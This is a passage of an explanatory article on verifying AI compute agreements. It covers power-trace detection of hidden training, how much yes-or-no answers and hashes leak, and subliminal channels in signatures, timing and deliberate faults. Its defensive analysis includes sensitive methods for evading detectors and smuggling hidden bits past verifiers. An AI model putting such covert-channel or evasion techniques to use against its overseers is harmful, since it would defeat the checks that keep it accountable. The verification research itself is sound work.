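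If the module taps only the outside link, the inspector can't see the computing itself. The tap can help expose the results of undeclared work when they leave, but the host could train a forbidden model and keep it in the building. It might also send out a short conclusion, such as which of several designs worked best, through a channel too slow to carry the model. Cankaya and colleagues suggest additional taps on the internal network to detect hidden work. Those taps would capture the arrays of numbers that the chips are processing, which would again expose parts of the model to the module.

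### Fingerprinting encrypted traffic

The host can hide even the requests and answers from the module by encrypting them first. A hash function works on any data, so the module can hash the encrypted version without reading it. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, the host stores the session keys with its own readable records. If the inspector later challenges a hash, the host hands over the encrypted data and the key so that the checking facility can read the data. By then the session is over, so the key no longer protects live traffic.

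A thief who broke into such a module would find only encrypted data, although the data's size, timing and destination would still show how busy the site was. The host has to store the keys and records for as long as the agreement requires, and that archive would itself be an attractive target.

The inspector mainly loses the ability to have the module check rules that depend on content. The module can't tell a customer's question from a stolen file, and nobody will find out which it was until a challenge selects that record. The challenge also works only if the host still has the key. A host with something to hide could claim to have lost the key by accident, so the parties could agree to treat a missing key as a violation.

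Hashing encrypted data also leaves a gap in the commitment, because the hash fixes the encrypted data but not the key. Some widely used encryption methods let a sender prepare one file that decrypts to different contents under different keys, so the inspector should ask for a hash of each key at the time of the session. Cankaya and colleagues also warn that a host free to choose the keys could hide a message in that choice, and they suggest that the two parties generate the keys jointly.

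Encryption inside the data center causes similar trouble for taps between servers. Baker and colleagues suggest that the host could release the keys only to analysis chips that it oversees itself. The inspector would then need some other reason to trust those chips.

### How much computing a power meter can rule out

A power meter handles no digital data. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, a preprint dated November 2026, examines whether such a meter can reveal hidden work. The study assumes, in the inspector's favor, that the host cannot forge the meter's readings, that the declared work really ran, and that the inspector has confirmed that work's number format, in this case 16-bit floating point.

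The host can still cheat, because some numbers take less energy to multiply than others. On Nvidia's A100 chip, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The inspector sees only the total energy, so it has to allow for the higher figure. The host can run the declared work on numbers that take less energy and use the difference for hidden work in 8-bit integers, which takes as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation. The inspector also knows the chip's overhead power only to within about 41 watts, which gives the host some more room for hidden work.

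Let h be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. The hidden work is then at most the smaller of two amounts:

energy limit = h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26

time limit = 2 × (1 − h)

Both limits are multiples of the number of 16-bit operations the chip could perform in the whole period at full speed. The 0.26 comes from the uncertain overhead. The time limit applies because hidden work has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free, and it includes a factor of 2 because the A100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The worst case for the inspector is at h = 0.42, where both limits equal 1.16.

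In the worst case, then, the meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the chip's full capacity in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the hidden operations use a faster format. When declared work takes up more than 42 percent of capacity, the chip's spare time limits hidden work more tightly than the meter does, so the meter adds nothing.

The 1.16 figure is an upper bound on what the meter might miss, and no one has shown that a host could hide that much. It assumes that the host gets the lowest-energy declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest-energy hidden work all at once. The lowest-energy hidden work in the measurements was multiplying zeros, which computes nothing useful. In a test, a cheating run hid 0.41 of the chip's capacity while using the same energy as an honest run. The true worst case for the A100 therefore lies between 0.41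 and 1.16, and even the lower figure is a problem for the inspector.

The inspector could lower the bound to about 0.34 by rerunning the declared work on its own hardware and measuring the energy it takes. But the energy also depends on the chip's clock speed and on where the data are held while the chip uses them. Unless the inspector knows both, the bound stays at about 1. According to the study, no verifier can observe them today. The chip could report its own clock speed, the data center could lock it, or an antenna could pick it up from outside, but none of these methods is ready in a form an inspector could trust.

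With further assumptions, the bound falls to 0.059. The most important assumption is that any hidden work resembles one of two AI workloads whose energy use the researchers measured, but a cheating host could run something else. The researchers took all the measurements on one model of chip, using its built-in energy counter. A meter on the power cable would also pick up cooling and conversion losses, which would make the bound looser.

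### What a power trace gives away

Power readings are much better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their software distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training stands out mainly because the current changes briefly when the chip updates the weights.

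They then disguised training in four ways, which reduced its speed by 28 to 69 percent. They tested each disguise on a detector trained on the other three. Three of the disguises were caught at least 99 percent of the time. The fourth, which mixed small weight updates into ordinary use, was caught only 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checked for the dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98 percent.

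*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested the reverse approach on an H200. The inspector first records the current during permitted work, then raises an alarm at anything that looks different. The method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including five kinds of disguised training, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The AI model had 168 million parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards, and nobody tuned the disguises to evade the detector.

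The method's weakness is the initial recording, which the inspector makes on the host's machines. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the half hour of recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one of the disguised runs. The monitor still caught undisguised training and raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so a simple test would not have revealed the problem.

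This sensitivity is a risk to the host, because an inspector entitled to know only whether a chip was training might learn much more from the same trace. *Energon* (2025) reports that language models running on data center chips had distinct power traces, which varied with the number of layers and attention heads, two basic features of a model's architecture. Gargiulo and Kulp also cite attacks that used physical side channels to recover architectures and even weights. Some of those attacks picked up electromagnetic emissions, so the antenna that might let an inspector measure the clock speed could also let them steal the model's design.

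The host could insist on a filter between the probe and the module. Gargiulo and Kulp found that most of the useful signal lies below about 20 kilohertz, and their detector worked nearly as well when they kept only one reading in 256. A filter could therefore remove the higher frequencies with little loss to the inspector. Nobody appears to have tested how much the remaining signal would reveal about a model's architecture.

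### How much uncertainty the inspector can accept

Measuring farther from the chip protects the host's secrets better but leaves the inspector more to infer. An interlock can establish which chips worked together, while a power meter can show only that the current looked like that of permitted work. An inspector can combine several distant readings, and Petrie and Aarne point out that a cheating host would then have to falsify all of them consistently. The host also has to consider what those readings reveal together.

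Baker and colleagues think that monitoring from outside the chip suits agreements that can tolerate a fairly small share of undeclared computing. In a large data center, a small share is still a lot of computing. The power study's bound applies to one chip, and nobody has extended it to a whole site. If its most favorable figure, 0.059, held for 100,000 chips, hidden work could equal up to the full output of 5,900 chips. Baker and colleagues count the use of thousands of chips for several months as large-scale. They also expect the tolerable share to shrink over time, as developers need less computing to reach a given capability and more chips become available. An agreement might therefore begin with distant sensors and later require modules closer to the chips, where more of the host's secrets could leak.

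## How much a yes-or-no answer or a hash reveals

Wherever the parties attach the module, it will probably have access to some secrets, so the host must also limit what leaves it. Showing only results protects the host's data only if the results themselves reveal little. The host therefore needs a way to measure what each answer reveals, and a limit on the total. This condition is missing from the common view that showing only results is enough. For example, an article in Lawfare describes techniques that let one state run agreed code on its private data and show a rival the result, and concludes that this protects the data because the rival sees nothing else.

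### Counting in bits

Information is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. A series of n such answers can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities, so it reveals at most n bits. An inspector looking for the one site in 1,000 that is training a certain model can't be sure of finding it with fewer than ten answers, because nine can distinguish only 512 possibilities.

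An answer that the inspector expected reveals less than a bit. An answer to which the inspector assigned probability p provides log₂(1/p) bits. If the inspector is 99 percent sure that a site complies, a "yes" provides about 0.015 bits and a "no" about 6.6. The average, weighted by how likely each answer is, is 0.08 bits, so a year of such daily answers would provide about 29 bits rather than 365. The average can't exceed one bit per answer as long as the inspector's probabilities are right, although a single surprising answer can.

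A missing report also counts as an answer. If the module can send "yes", "no" or nothing, each day has three possible outcomes and can reveal up to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

To limit what a cheating host can smuggle out, *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes that the inspector pick outputs at random and have the host show that a permitted computation would have produced them. The better that computation predicts an output, the less the host can hide in it. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that if a language model has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens (words or pieces of words), a host that chose each token freely could hide about 17 bits in it. If the inspector can rerun the model, they estimate that small numerical differences between runs still leave room for about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could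 send out 40 million bits a second, enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three days.

### Small secrets and slow leaks

The number of bits leaked doesn't measure how much the leak harms the host. Suppose an agreement exempts military sites, and the module first checks whether the rule applies to the building it is in. A one-bit "no" would reveal to the inspector that the site does military work. A terabyte of random test data could leak without harming anyone.

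A speed limit that protects a model's weights may not protect smaller secrets, even at the two very low rates in the table.

| Secret | Size in bits | At 1 bit a second | At 1 bit a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a site does military work | 1 | 1 second | 1 day |
| Which of eight designs worked best | 3 | 3 seconds | 3 days |
| Encryption key | 256 | about 4 minutes | about 8 months |
| Note of 1,000 characters on a training method | 8,000 | about 2 hours | 22 years |
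| One-terabyte model | 8 trillion | 250,000 years | 22 billion years |

Slowing the output to one bit a day helps, but a module that stays in place for ten years could still send 3,650 bits, enough for 14 keys. Changing the keys often is only a partial remedy, because an inspector who has recorded the host's encrypted traffic can still read it with a leaked old key. It is safer to keep keys out of the module's reach and to limit the total number of bits as well as the rate.

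### Repeated questions

Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that a model must take fewer than X operations to train. One answer about an agreed X reveals little. But suppose the inspector knows only that a training run took between 10²⁴ and 10²⁸ operations, and may choose a new X for each question. The inspector can soon find the actual figure by starting at 10²⁶, the middle of the range in powers of ten, and halving the remaining range with each question. For a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the questions would go as follows.

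| Did the run take more than ... | Answer | Range that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶? | Yes | 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ |
| 10²⁷? | No | 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ |
| 3.16 × 10²⁶? | No | 1.00 to 3.16 × 10²⁶ |
| 1.78 × 10²⁶? | Yes | 1.78 to 3.16 × 10²⁶ |
| 2.37 × 10²⁶? | Yes | 2.37 to 3.16 × 10²⁶ |
| 2.74 × 10²⁶? | Yes | 2.74 to 3.16 × 10²⁶ |
| 2.94 × 10²⁶? | Yes | 2.94 to 3.16 × 10²⁶ |

After seven answers, the top of the range is less than 10 percent above the bottom. The range initially covers four powers of ten, and a 10 percent margin covers log₁₀ 1.1 of a power of ten, so the search takes log₂(4 / log₁₀ 1.1) ≈ 6.6 answers, rounded up to seven. Three more answers would narrow the margin to 1 percent.

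The parties can defend against this by fixing the questions in advance. An inspector who had to name every threshold before hearing any answer would need 127 of them to get the same precision. The parties also have to restrict the form of the questions, because seven fixed questions would still be enough if each asked for one binary digit of the run's position in the range. Every question should therefore test an agreed rule and nothing else.

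Even fixed thresholds can reveal more than the parties intended if the module keeps reporting on a quantity that grows. Suppose it reports daily whether a run has passed 10²⁵ operations and whether it has passed 10²⁶, and the run passes them 90 days apart. The inspector can work out that the host performed about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second between the two, which means about 29,000 chips if each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ a second. A single answer at the end of the run would hide this, but the inspector would then learn of a violation only after the model was finished.

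The number of answers also needs a cap that covers all the modules together, because otherwise the inspector could spread its questions over several sites that worked on the same run. Combining answers greatly reduces how much they can reveal. The 3,200 random challenges in the gateway design could produce 3,200 separate results or one result for the whole batch. The single result reveals at most one bit, and if every record passes, it gives the inspector the same assurance as the separate results.

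Rules for asking new questions about old records are harder to settle. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya argues that the evidence should be detailed enough to test for many kinds of violation and that the parties should be able to reprogram the checks as the rules change, and expects coarse totals, such as the number of operations in a training run, to reveal too little to expose covert development. That is a good reason for the inspector to want flexibility, but the host can't estimate what its archive will reveal without knowing what the inspector will ask in five years. One compromise would be to apply a new question only to records made after both parties approve the question. Applying it to older records would need the host's separate consent and would count against the same cap.

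### The warhead privacy measure

How much an inspector learns from an answer also depends on what the inspector believed beforehand. Macdonald and Kemp (2018), in *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols*, propose a measure that takes this into account. They start with a property that the warhead's owner wants to hide, such as its mix of isotopes, and with the probability that the inspector gives to each possible value. The inspector revises those probabilities after the test. For one warhead,

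learning = log₂ (probability of the true value after the test ÷ probability before it)

If the inspector gave the true value a probability of 1/16 before the test and 1/4 after it, they have learned two bits. If a misleading reading instead lowers the probability from 1/16 to 1/32, they have learned minus one bit. The more common measure, based on entropy, tracks only how uncertain the inspector is, so growing confidence in a wrong value would count as learning.

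Averaged over many warheads and readings, the formula becomes

average learning = I(Θ; X) + D(p_true(X) ‖ p₀(X))

where Θ is the hidden property and X is the reading. The first term, which Macdonald and Kemp call natural learning, measures how closely the readings depend on the property. The second, corrective learning, measures how far the readings differ from what the inspector expected. Neither can be negative. The owner can calculate the first without knowing what the inspector believes, which gives a minimum for the average amount the inspector will learn. There is no general maximum.

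Corrective learning matters even for a yes-or-no answer. Suppose half of a host's sites do military work, a module correctly reports whether each site does, and the inspector had expected only one site in 16 to be military. Natural learning is one bit per site and corrective learning is about 1.05, so the inspector learns about 2.05 bits per answer on average. An inspector with accurate expectations learns at most one bit per answer on average, but one whose expectations were badly wrong can learn more.

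Macdonald and Kemp tested the measure on 10,000 simulated warheads. Each had one hidden number, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 7, and the simulated inspector took up to 100 noisy readings of it. The new measure correlated at 0.88 with the error in the inspector's best estimate, compared with 0.45 for the entropy measure. They then disguised the readings by adding a random number unknown to the inspector. The inspector's estimates settled on wrong values, on average 9.5 away from the mean. The new measure fell in almost every case, while the entropy measure kept rising as the inspector grew more confident.

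The basic formula assumes that the inspector understands the measuring process as well as the owner does. The owner also has to guess the inspector's prior beliefs to calculate the second term, and has to decide which properties are worth protecting. It can weight each one and add up the results, but is unlikely to share the weights, since they would show which secrets it values most.

Macdonald and Kemp suggest that the measure could work for other private data, such as medical records. An AI host could use it to compare possible reports before agreeing to one. The host could estimate the first term more reliably than the second, because it can't know what the inspector has already learned from satellites and spies. The measure covers only the readings that both parties know about, so it would miss anything a doctored module sent by another route.

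An inspector usually learns less from each additional reading of the same object. The inspector in the threshold example avoids this by using each answer to choose the next question.

### Why a hash normally reveals nothing useful

If the data are unpredictable and the hash function is sound, the inspector can use a hash only to check a file that the host later produces. This is true even though a hash is much longer than a yes-or-no answer. Modern hashes are typically 256 or 512 bits long, which is at least as long as an encryption key. To work backward from a 256-bit hash to the file, the inspector would have to try about 2²⁵⁶ files, a number with 78 digits. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019) said they knew of no successful attack of this kind on the hash functions that the US standards agency recommends.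 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the algorithms, so we can't tell from the announcement whether any particular hash function is affected.

A hash doesn't protect data that the inspector can guess. Suppose the host hashes a record that contains only the number of chips at a site, and the inspector knows the number is below a million. An ordinary computer can hash every number up to a million in a few seconds, so the inspector can see which result matches.

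The escrow that Philippe and colleagues designed shows how such a weakness could arise in a treaty. It would let North Korea commit to a full list of its nuclear sites without handing the United States a list of targets. North Korea would lay a grid of 151,200 points over its map and make an entry for each point, including the empty ones. It would hash each entry, then repeatedly combine the hashes in pairs and hash each pair until one hash remained, and publish that hash. To reveal a site later, it would show that site's entry and the few other hashes needed to recompute the published one.

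One of those hashes belongs to a neighboring point on the grid. If the entry for that point were just "nothing here", the United States could hash those words and compare the two hashes. A match would show that the point was empty, and a mismatch would suggest that North Korea had something there. The escrow prevents this by including a secret random number in the data before hashing. It also includes a number from the inspectors, which proves that North Korea made the commitment after receiving that number.

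AI traffic is usually much harder to guess, but an inspector could plant data it already knows. Its agents could send an unusual request to the host's public chatbot and keep the reply. If the module hashed each exchange separately and added nothing secret, the inspector might find the matching hash in that day's list and learn which building had handled the request. In the gateway design, the parties can choose how many packets go into each hash, and mixing in other customers' traffic would defeat the search. Identical files also have identical hashes, so the inspector could see that the host loaded the same file every morning without knowing what was in it.

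### Who chooses the random data

Secret random data solves both problems, but someone has to choose it. If the inspector's module does, it can try random strings until one makes the hash begin with 20 bits of its choice, which takes about a million tries. Thirteen such hashes could smuggle out a 256-bit key, and each would look normal. A host that chooses the strings could hide messages in the same way. The parties could generate the random data jointly, but the inspector must not learn the result, or it could go back to guessing.

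Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, describe a warhead-tracking system that gives each state less freedom to choose its random strings, because the state calculates them all from one long-term secret key. If the state had to commit to that key at the start, and a later check could confirm that it had used it, the state could not choose the strings for individual records at all. But an inspector who stole the key could test guesses about every record the state had ever made.

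The United States and Russia are also unlikely to trust each other's hash functions, so Perry and Zhukov put each record through one American and one Russian function and send both results. To replace a record, a cheat would need a different file that gave the same results under both functions. This protects the inspector better than the host, because the inspector receives both results and could learn the record if either function had a flaw that exposed its input. Philippe and colleagues point to more elaborate combinations that keep each necessary property as long as one of the functions has it.

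Opening part of a record can also reveal parts that stay sealed. In Perry and Zhukov's system, each field of a record, such as the warhead's location or the operation performed on it, has its own hash, so a state can open one field at a time. In one example, Russia asks about a sealed American record, and the United States reveals that it describes maintenance at the Pantex plant in Texas, along with the link to the previous record for the same warhead. From the treaty's rules about which events may follow which, Russia can deduce that the previous record has the same location and lists the warhead as inactive. An AI agreement could have the same problem. If its rules said that a training run must stay at one site, opening the location in one day's record would reveal where the whole run took place.

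### What a "no" costs

As long as every answer is "yes", the host discloses very little. After a "no", the inspector will want to know why, and the host can't safely refuse to explain. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume a violation if a state won't cooperate, as they can in nuclear non-proliferation.

Perry and Zhukov give an example of an innocent exception. Russia sends a warhead by rail from Trekhgorny to Komsomolsk-on-Amur, a journey that must take between 72 and 80 hours under the treaty's rules, but a blizzard delays the train by 24 hours. Normally Russia would send a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals only that the new record obeys the rules. It can't produce one for this journey, so it has to flag an exception and reveal its explanation, which the United States can accept or refer to a joint commission. The United States now knows that a warhead was travelling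 through a blizzard, and weather reports may show roughly where.

At an AI site, each stage of explaining a mismatch could release far more than the one before. Suppose the host keeps a million records a day, and one of them doesn't match when the parties rerun the work. Identifying that record takes about 20 bits. If the record is one megabyte long, showing it to the inspector releases 8 million bits. If that doesn't settle the matter, the inspector may ask for maintenance logs, interviews with staff or a visit to the machines, and there is no obvious way to measure how much those would reveal.

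Cankaya points out that a failed check doesn't show what caused it. The cause could be cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or a mistake in the checking software. The checks won't deter cheating if the host can dismiss every failed check as a malfunction, and the agreement will soon collapse if the inspector treats every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on stages of disclosure that end in a finding of either error or malice, but doesn't specify the procedure and asks readers for suggestions.

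The number of false alarms will largely determine whether the parties can tolerate such a procedure. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day. If it made three million checks a day and one in a million failed by accident, the parties would have more than 1,000 disputes a year. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) offers a way to reduce them, at least when the host is running finished models. It concludes that an inspector who knows the relevant settings can exactly reproduce the results of modern systems for running models. Each check then either passes or fails, so nobody has to argue about whether a small numerical difference is suspicious. But the host has to supply details such as its software versions and how it groups customers' requests, which may themselves be secrets.

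An inspector who learns more from a "no" than from a "yes" also has a reason to cause a "no". It could build a module that reports false mismatches, or propose a test that honest work sometimes fails. The host could insist that its own equipment confirm a failure before the inspector asks for more, but a cheating host would deny the failure. Another option is to limit how many investigations the inspector can take to each stage in a year. However, a host that knew the limit had been reached could break the rules for the rest of the year. The parties could reduce this risk by counting only false alarms toward the limit.

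## Hidden messages inside permitted outputs

A limit of one bit a day protects the host only if the daily message carries nothing else. A real message also has a format, a signature and a time of arrival, and whoever built the module may be able to use any of these to send other information. Cryptographers have studied this problem since the late 1970s, when one of them found it in a plan for counting American missiles.

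### Counting missiles in 1,000 silos

*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts that in 1978 the United States was considering a way for the Soviet Union to count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, puts the number of missiles at 100. Under the plan, which the press called the "missile shell game", giant trucks would shuffle the missiles between silos at random, so a Soviet first strike would have to destroy all 1,000 silos to be sure of destroying the missiles.

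Klaus Schmeh describes the proposed counting device in a 2018 ScienceBlogs post. Each silo would contain a sealed unit with sensors, a transmitter and a Soviet-built cryptographic module. The module would sign a one-bit answer, "missile" or "no missile", and the Americans would forward it to Moscow. The signature would assure the Soviets that the Americans had not forged the answer. More than 100 "missile" answers would mean that the United States had broken the agreement.

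Experts had already approved the protocol when it reached Sandia National Laboratories, which was helping to design the hardware. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer there, realized that the Soviet module could hide extra information in what it sent. Ten bits would be enough to identify the silo, since they can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 silos. One such message from each full silo would give Moscow the location of every missile.

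A slower leak could also have worked, because silos don't move. A unit that could hide only two bits in each message could transmit its address in five messages. If Moscow could then recognize that unit's signature, every truthful report of a missile from it would reveal that missile's location.

The United States never used the scheme. Schmeh reports that Simmons attributed this to the high cost rather than the flaw, which the National Security Agency thought would be easy to prevent in practice. A later missile treaty relied on sampling, according to *Nuclear Command and Control*. The Russians could name 20 silos, and the Americans would uncover them for Russian satellites to see.

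Some details of the story are uncertain, though the flaw would be the same for any missile. Schmeh says that the SALT II treaty of 1979 set the limit of 100, but one of his readers objected that the treaty did not require cuts to Minuteman missiles. Schmeh wonders whether Simmons was thinking of a different missile, the MX. The abstract of Simmons's history mentions the year, the Minuteman and the 1,000 silos, but not the number of missiles.

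### The prisoners' problem

The treaty work was classified, so Simmons presented the problem to other cryptographers in 1983 as a story about prisoners. Two accomplices in separate cells can exchange messages only through the warden's agents. The warden reads everything and allows the exchange because he hopes to fool one of them with a forged message. The prisoners expect forgeries, so they insist on authenticating each message. They also have to hide their escape planning in messages that look harmless. Simmons called the hidden route a subliminal channel. In the missile case, the Soviet module and Moscow corresponded to the prisoners, and the United States to the warden.

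*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains what must be given up to send a hidden message. In Simmons's example, the sender adds 16 zeros to a 48-bit message, then encrypts all 64 bits. The receiver expects the zeros and treats them as proof that the message is genuine. The host holds a key that can decrypt messages but not encrypt them, so it can read each message before passing it on but can forge one only by guessing. Only 2⁴⁸ of the 2⁶⁴ possible encrypted strings decrypt to something that ends in 16 zeros, so a guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of succeeding.

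Now suppose that the sender has secretly chosen a cipher in which two different strings decrypt to the same message. The host decrypts whichever string arrives and finds exactly the text it expected. The receiver can also tell which of the two strings the sender used, and that choice conveys one hidden bit. If each message has 2ʰ valid strings, the sender can hide h bits, but a forger also has 2ʰ times as many valid strings to hit:

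chance of a successful forgery = 2ᵐ⁺ʰ / 2ᵐ⁺ʳ = 1 / 2ʳ⁻ʰ

Each hidden bit therefore removes one bit of authentication, and h must be smaller than r, because at h = r every string would pass as genuine. In Simmons's example, hiding ten bits would raise the host's chance of forging a message to one in 64.

Hiding a message weakens the inspector's own authentication, but too little to discourage a spy today. With 128 bits of authentication, hiding ten bits still leaves 118, which nobody could guess. The host is also unlikely to notice the weakening. Simmons showed that detecting the hidden channel could be as hard as breaking the cipher.

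### Free choices in digital signatures

Digital signatures can carry a hidden message without weakening authentication. The holder of a secret key computes a signature from a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. In many schemes, including ElGamal and the US government's Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), the signer picks a new random number for each signature, so one message has an enormous number of valid signatures. In the two schemes that Simmons examined in 1985, a signed message was about three times as long as the message alone. About a third of the bits carried the message, a third provided authentication, and the rest were unused, so they could hold a hidden message.

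*The Newton Channel*, by Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues, describes two ways to hide a message in a signature. The first is trial and error, as with hashes. The module tries random numbers until part of the signature matches the message, which takes about a thousand tries for ten bits. The second works if the inspector knows the module's signing key. The inspector can then calculate the random number from the signature, so the number can be the message.

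According to Simmons, by 1998 a signature in the most popular schemes could hide a couple of hundred bits. A module would need 26 reports to send a 256-bit encryption key at ten bits per report, but only two at 200 bits per report.

Sharing the signing key would normally be a serious drawback, because anyone who has it can forge the sender's signature, but an inspector whose own engineers built the module may not mind.

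According to Anderson and colleagues, *Subliminal Communication is Easy Using the DSA* (Simmons, 1994) claimed that the DSA standard appeared to offer as much room for hidden messages as possible. A senior National Security Agency official denied that this was the aim. Anderson and colleagues sided with the official because they had found a further hidden channel in ElGamal that DSA closes. However, DSA still lets the signer choose the random number freely.

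### A module that signs "compliant"

Suppose a governance module sends one report a day, consisting of the word "compliant", the date and a DSA signature. A doctored module could send much more than the one-bit answer.

| Part of the report | What it could carry | Remedy | What the remedy requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and layout | 3 bits if eight versions are acceptable | One fixed format | Agreement on every character |
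| Signature | About 10 bits after a thousand tries; perhaps 200 if the inspector has the signing key | A scheme with one valid signature per message | Proof that the module's key is sound |
| Time of sending | About 16 bits if the module may report at any second of the day | A fixed schedule | Equipment that controls the moment of release |
| Failure to report | Up to 1 bit a day | A limit on faults | An agreed normal failure rate |

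A module free to report at any of the 86,400 seconds in a day can convey log₂ 86,400 ≈ 16.4 bits through its timing. It could identify one silo in 1,000 with a single message, even if its signature were honestly generated. Removing signals from the timing or the light itself requires separate equipment between the module and the inspector.

### Leaving the module no choice

The general way to keep hidden messages out of the report's contents is to remove any freedom in how the module writes them. Fixing the format is the easiest part. The parties can agree on two exact reports, one for "compliant" and one for "not compliant", in which only the date changes. This rules out error messages and diagnostic codes, which makes a broken module harder to repair.

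*Nuclear Command and Control* recommends replacing DSA with a fully deterministic signature scheme such as RSA. If RSA formats the message in a fixed way before signing it, and its key is sound, each message has exactly one valid signature. The host can't calculate that signature in advance because it doesn't have the signing key, but it can use the public key to check the signature it receives. If the check passes, the host knows that no other signature would have been valid for that message.

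The signature scheme must accept only one signature for each message. A signing procedure that always gives the same result does not guarantee this. Some versions of DSA, for example, calculate the "random" number from the message and the secret key by a fixed recipe. A doctored module could choose another number, and the host could not tell, because checking the recipe requires the secret key. The requirement may become harder to meet, because future quantum computers could break RSA, and ML-DSA, the main American standard for replacing it, allows many valid signatures for the same message.

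The host also needs proof that the module's key is sound, because a badly formed key might allow several valid signatures. In *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988), the sender proves once, in zero knowledge, that its public key has the right form. Desmedt also notes that the public key could contain a hidden message, but only a small one, because the key stays the same. If the module generates its key before anyone connects the module to the host's machines, the key can't contain anything the module learned there.

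The designers of seismic sensors for monitoring a nuclear test ban used RSA signatures and planned for each sensor package to generate its own keys after both sides had sealed it. Otherwise, as *Nuclear Command and Control* explains, a state could disown a signed message by claiming that the official in charge of the keys had defected.

If the parties have to use a signature scheme with random numbers, they can generate the numbers together. In Desmedt's protocol, the sender commits to a number without revealing it, and the warden, a role Desmedt suggests the host country could play, supplies a second number. The sender has to sign with the product of the two, which neither side controls, and reveal its own number so that the warden can check the result before passing it on. The module and the host have to exchange messages this way for every report, and Desmedt considered the signature system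 less practical than a related method for authenticating messages.

The sender can still stop and try again whenever the product doesn't suit its hidden message, because it learns the product before the warden receives the signature. *Communicating Through Subliminal-Free Signatures* (Teşeleanu, 2021) shows that deliberate stops can convey a few bits even in signatures designed to prevent hidden messages, although frequent stops would make the warden suspicious.

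The third remedy is to restrict the module to outputs that the host can calculate for itself. In the gateway design for data center traffic, which is still only a specification, the module sends hashes of the traffic. A host with its own copy of the traffic can compute the same hashes and compare them. Both sides need identical data in the same order and the same rule for separating records. If the module adds random data before hashing, the host must know that data too. To verify a "compliant" report, the host must be able to run the same check on the same records.

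The inspector may object that a host able to run the check can also adjust forbidden work until it passes. The inspector can partly prevent this by randomly selecting which records to check, and naming them only after the host has committed to all of them. The host can then calculate the correct answer but can no longer change the records. But the host still knows the rule and can design its work to barely comply.

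### Deliberate faults

A module with no freedom in what it reports can still convey one bit by failing to report. For example, the inspector's engineers could build it to crash in its first week if the site does military work. Desmedt found the same one-bit channel in his authentication protocol, where the sender can stop the exchange. He points out that the warden sees the stop and can punish the sender, so the bit isn't subliminal in Simmons's sense. The receiver also can't be sure who caused the stop, since the warden could have done it.

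A module will sometimes fail by accident, so the host can't treat every fault as espionage. One proposal for AI verification is a fault budget, in which the parties agree in advance how often faults may occur and treat a higher rate as suspicious. They would first have to test the equipment to learn how often it fails by accident.

Counting one bit for each fault makes such a budget look safer than it is, because the module can also choose when to fail. Suppose it reports daily and may miss up to three reports a year. The number of possible patterns is

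1 + 365 + 66,430 + 8,038,030 ≈ 8.1 million

where the terms count the ways to have no faults, one, two or three. Since log₂ 8.1 million ≈ 23, the module could send about 23 bits a year, not three. That is enough to name two silos, though a 256-bit key would take 11 years.

The parties could reduce this by hiding the dates. If the inspector received only the total number of faults at the end of the year, the four possible totals could carry no more than two bits. But the inspector might not learn for months that a module had stopped working. Monthly totals would be a compromise. With the same limit of three faults a year, they allow 455 possible patterns, or about 9 bits.

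The budget also has to account for faults that the host causes. A host that wanted to hide a forbidden job could cut the module's power and call it an accident, so the inspector will want a small budget as well.

### Why exact prediction protects the host

If the host knows exactly what a correct report looks like and checks each report before releasing it, it can block any that deviate. When the host would accept N different versions of a report, the contents can hide at most log₂ N bits. With only one acceptable version, that limit is log₂ 1 = 0, so the inspector learns nothing from the contents except the agreed answer.

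This protection is strong because the host doesn't have to find the backdoor or guess how the hidden message is encoded. But the host does have to predict the whole message, including the parts that look random. In the missile case, the Americans could have confirmed that every message contained the correct answer and still missed the leak, because many different signatures could accompany that answer.

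If the host tolerates any error in the module's output, the module can again hide messages there. Suppose the host accepted a 256-bit hash with at most one wrong bit, in case the cable had garbled it. Then 257 versions would pass, and the module could send 8 hidden bits by choosing among them. If a report included a power reading that the host could reproduce only to within five units either way, 11 values would pass, enough for about 3.5 hidden bits.

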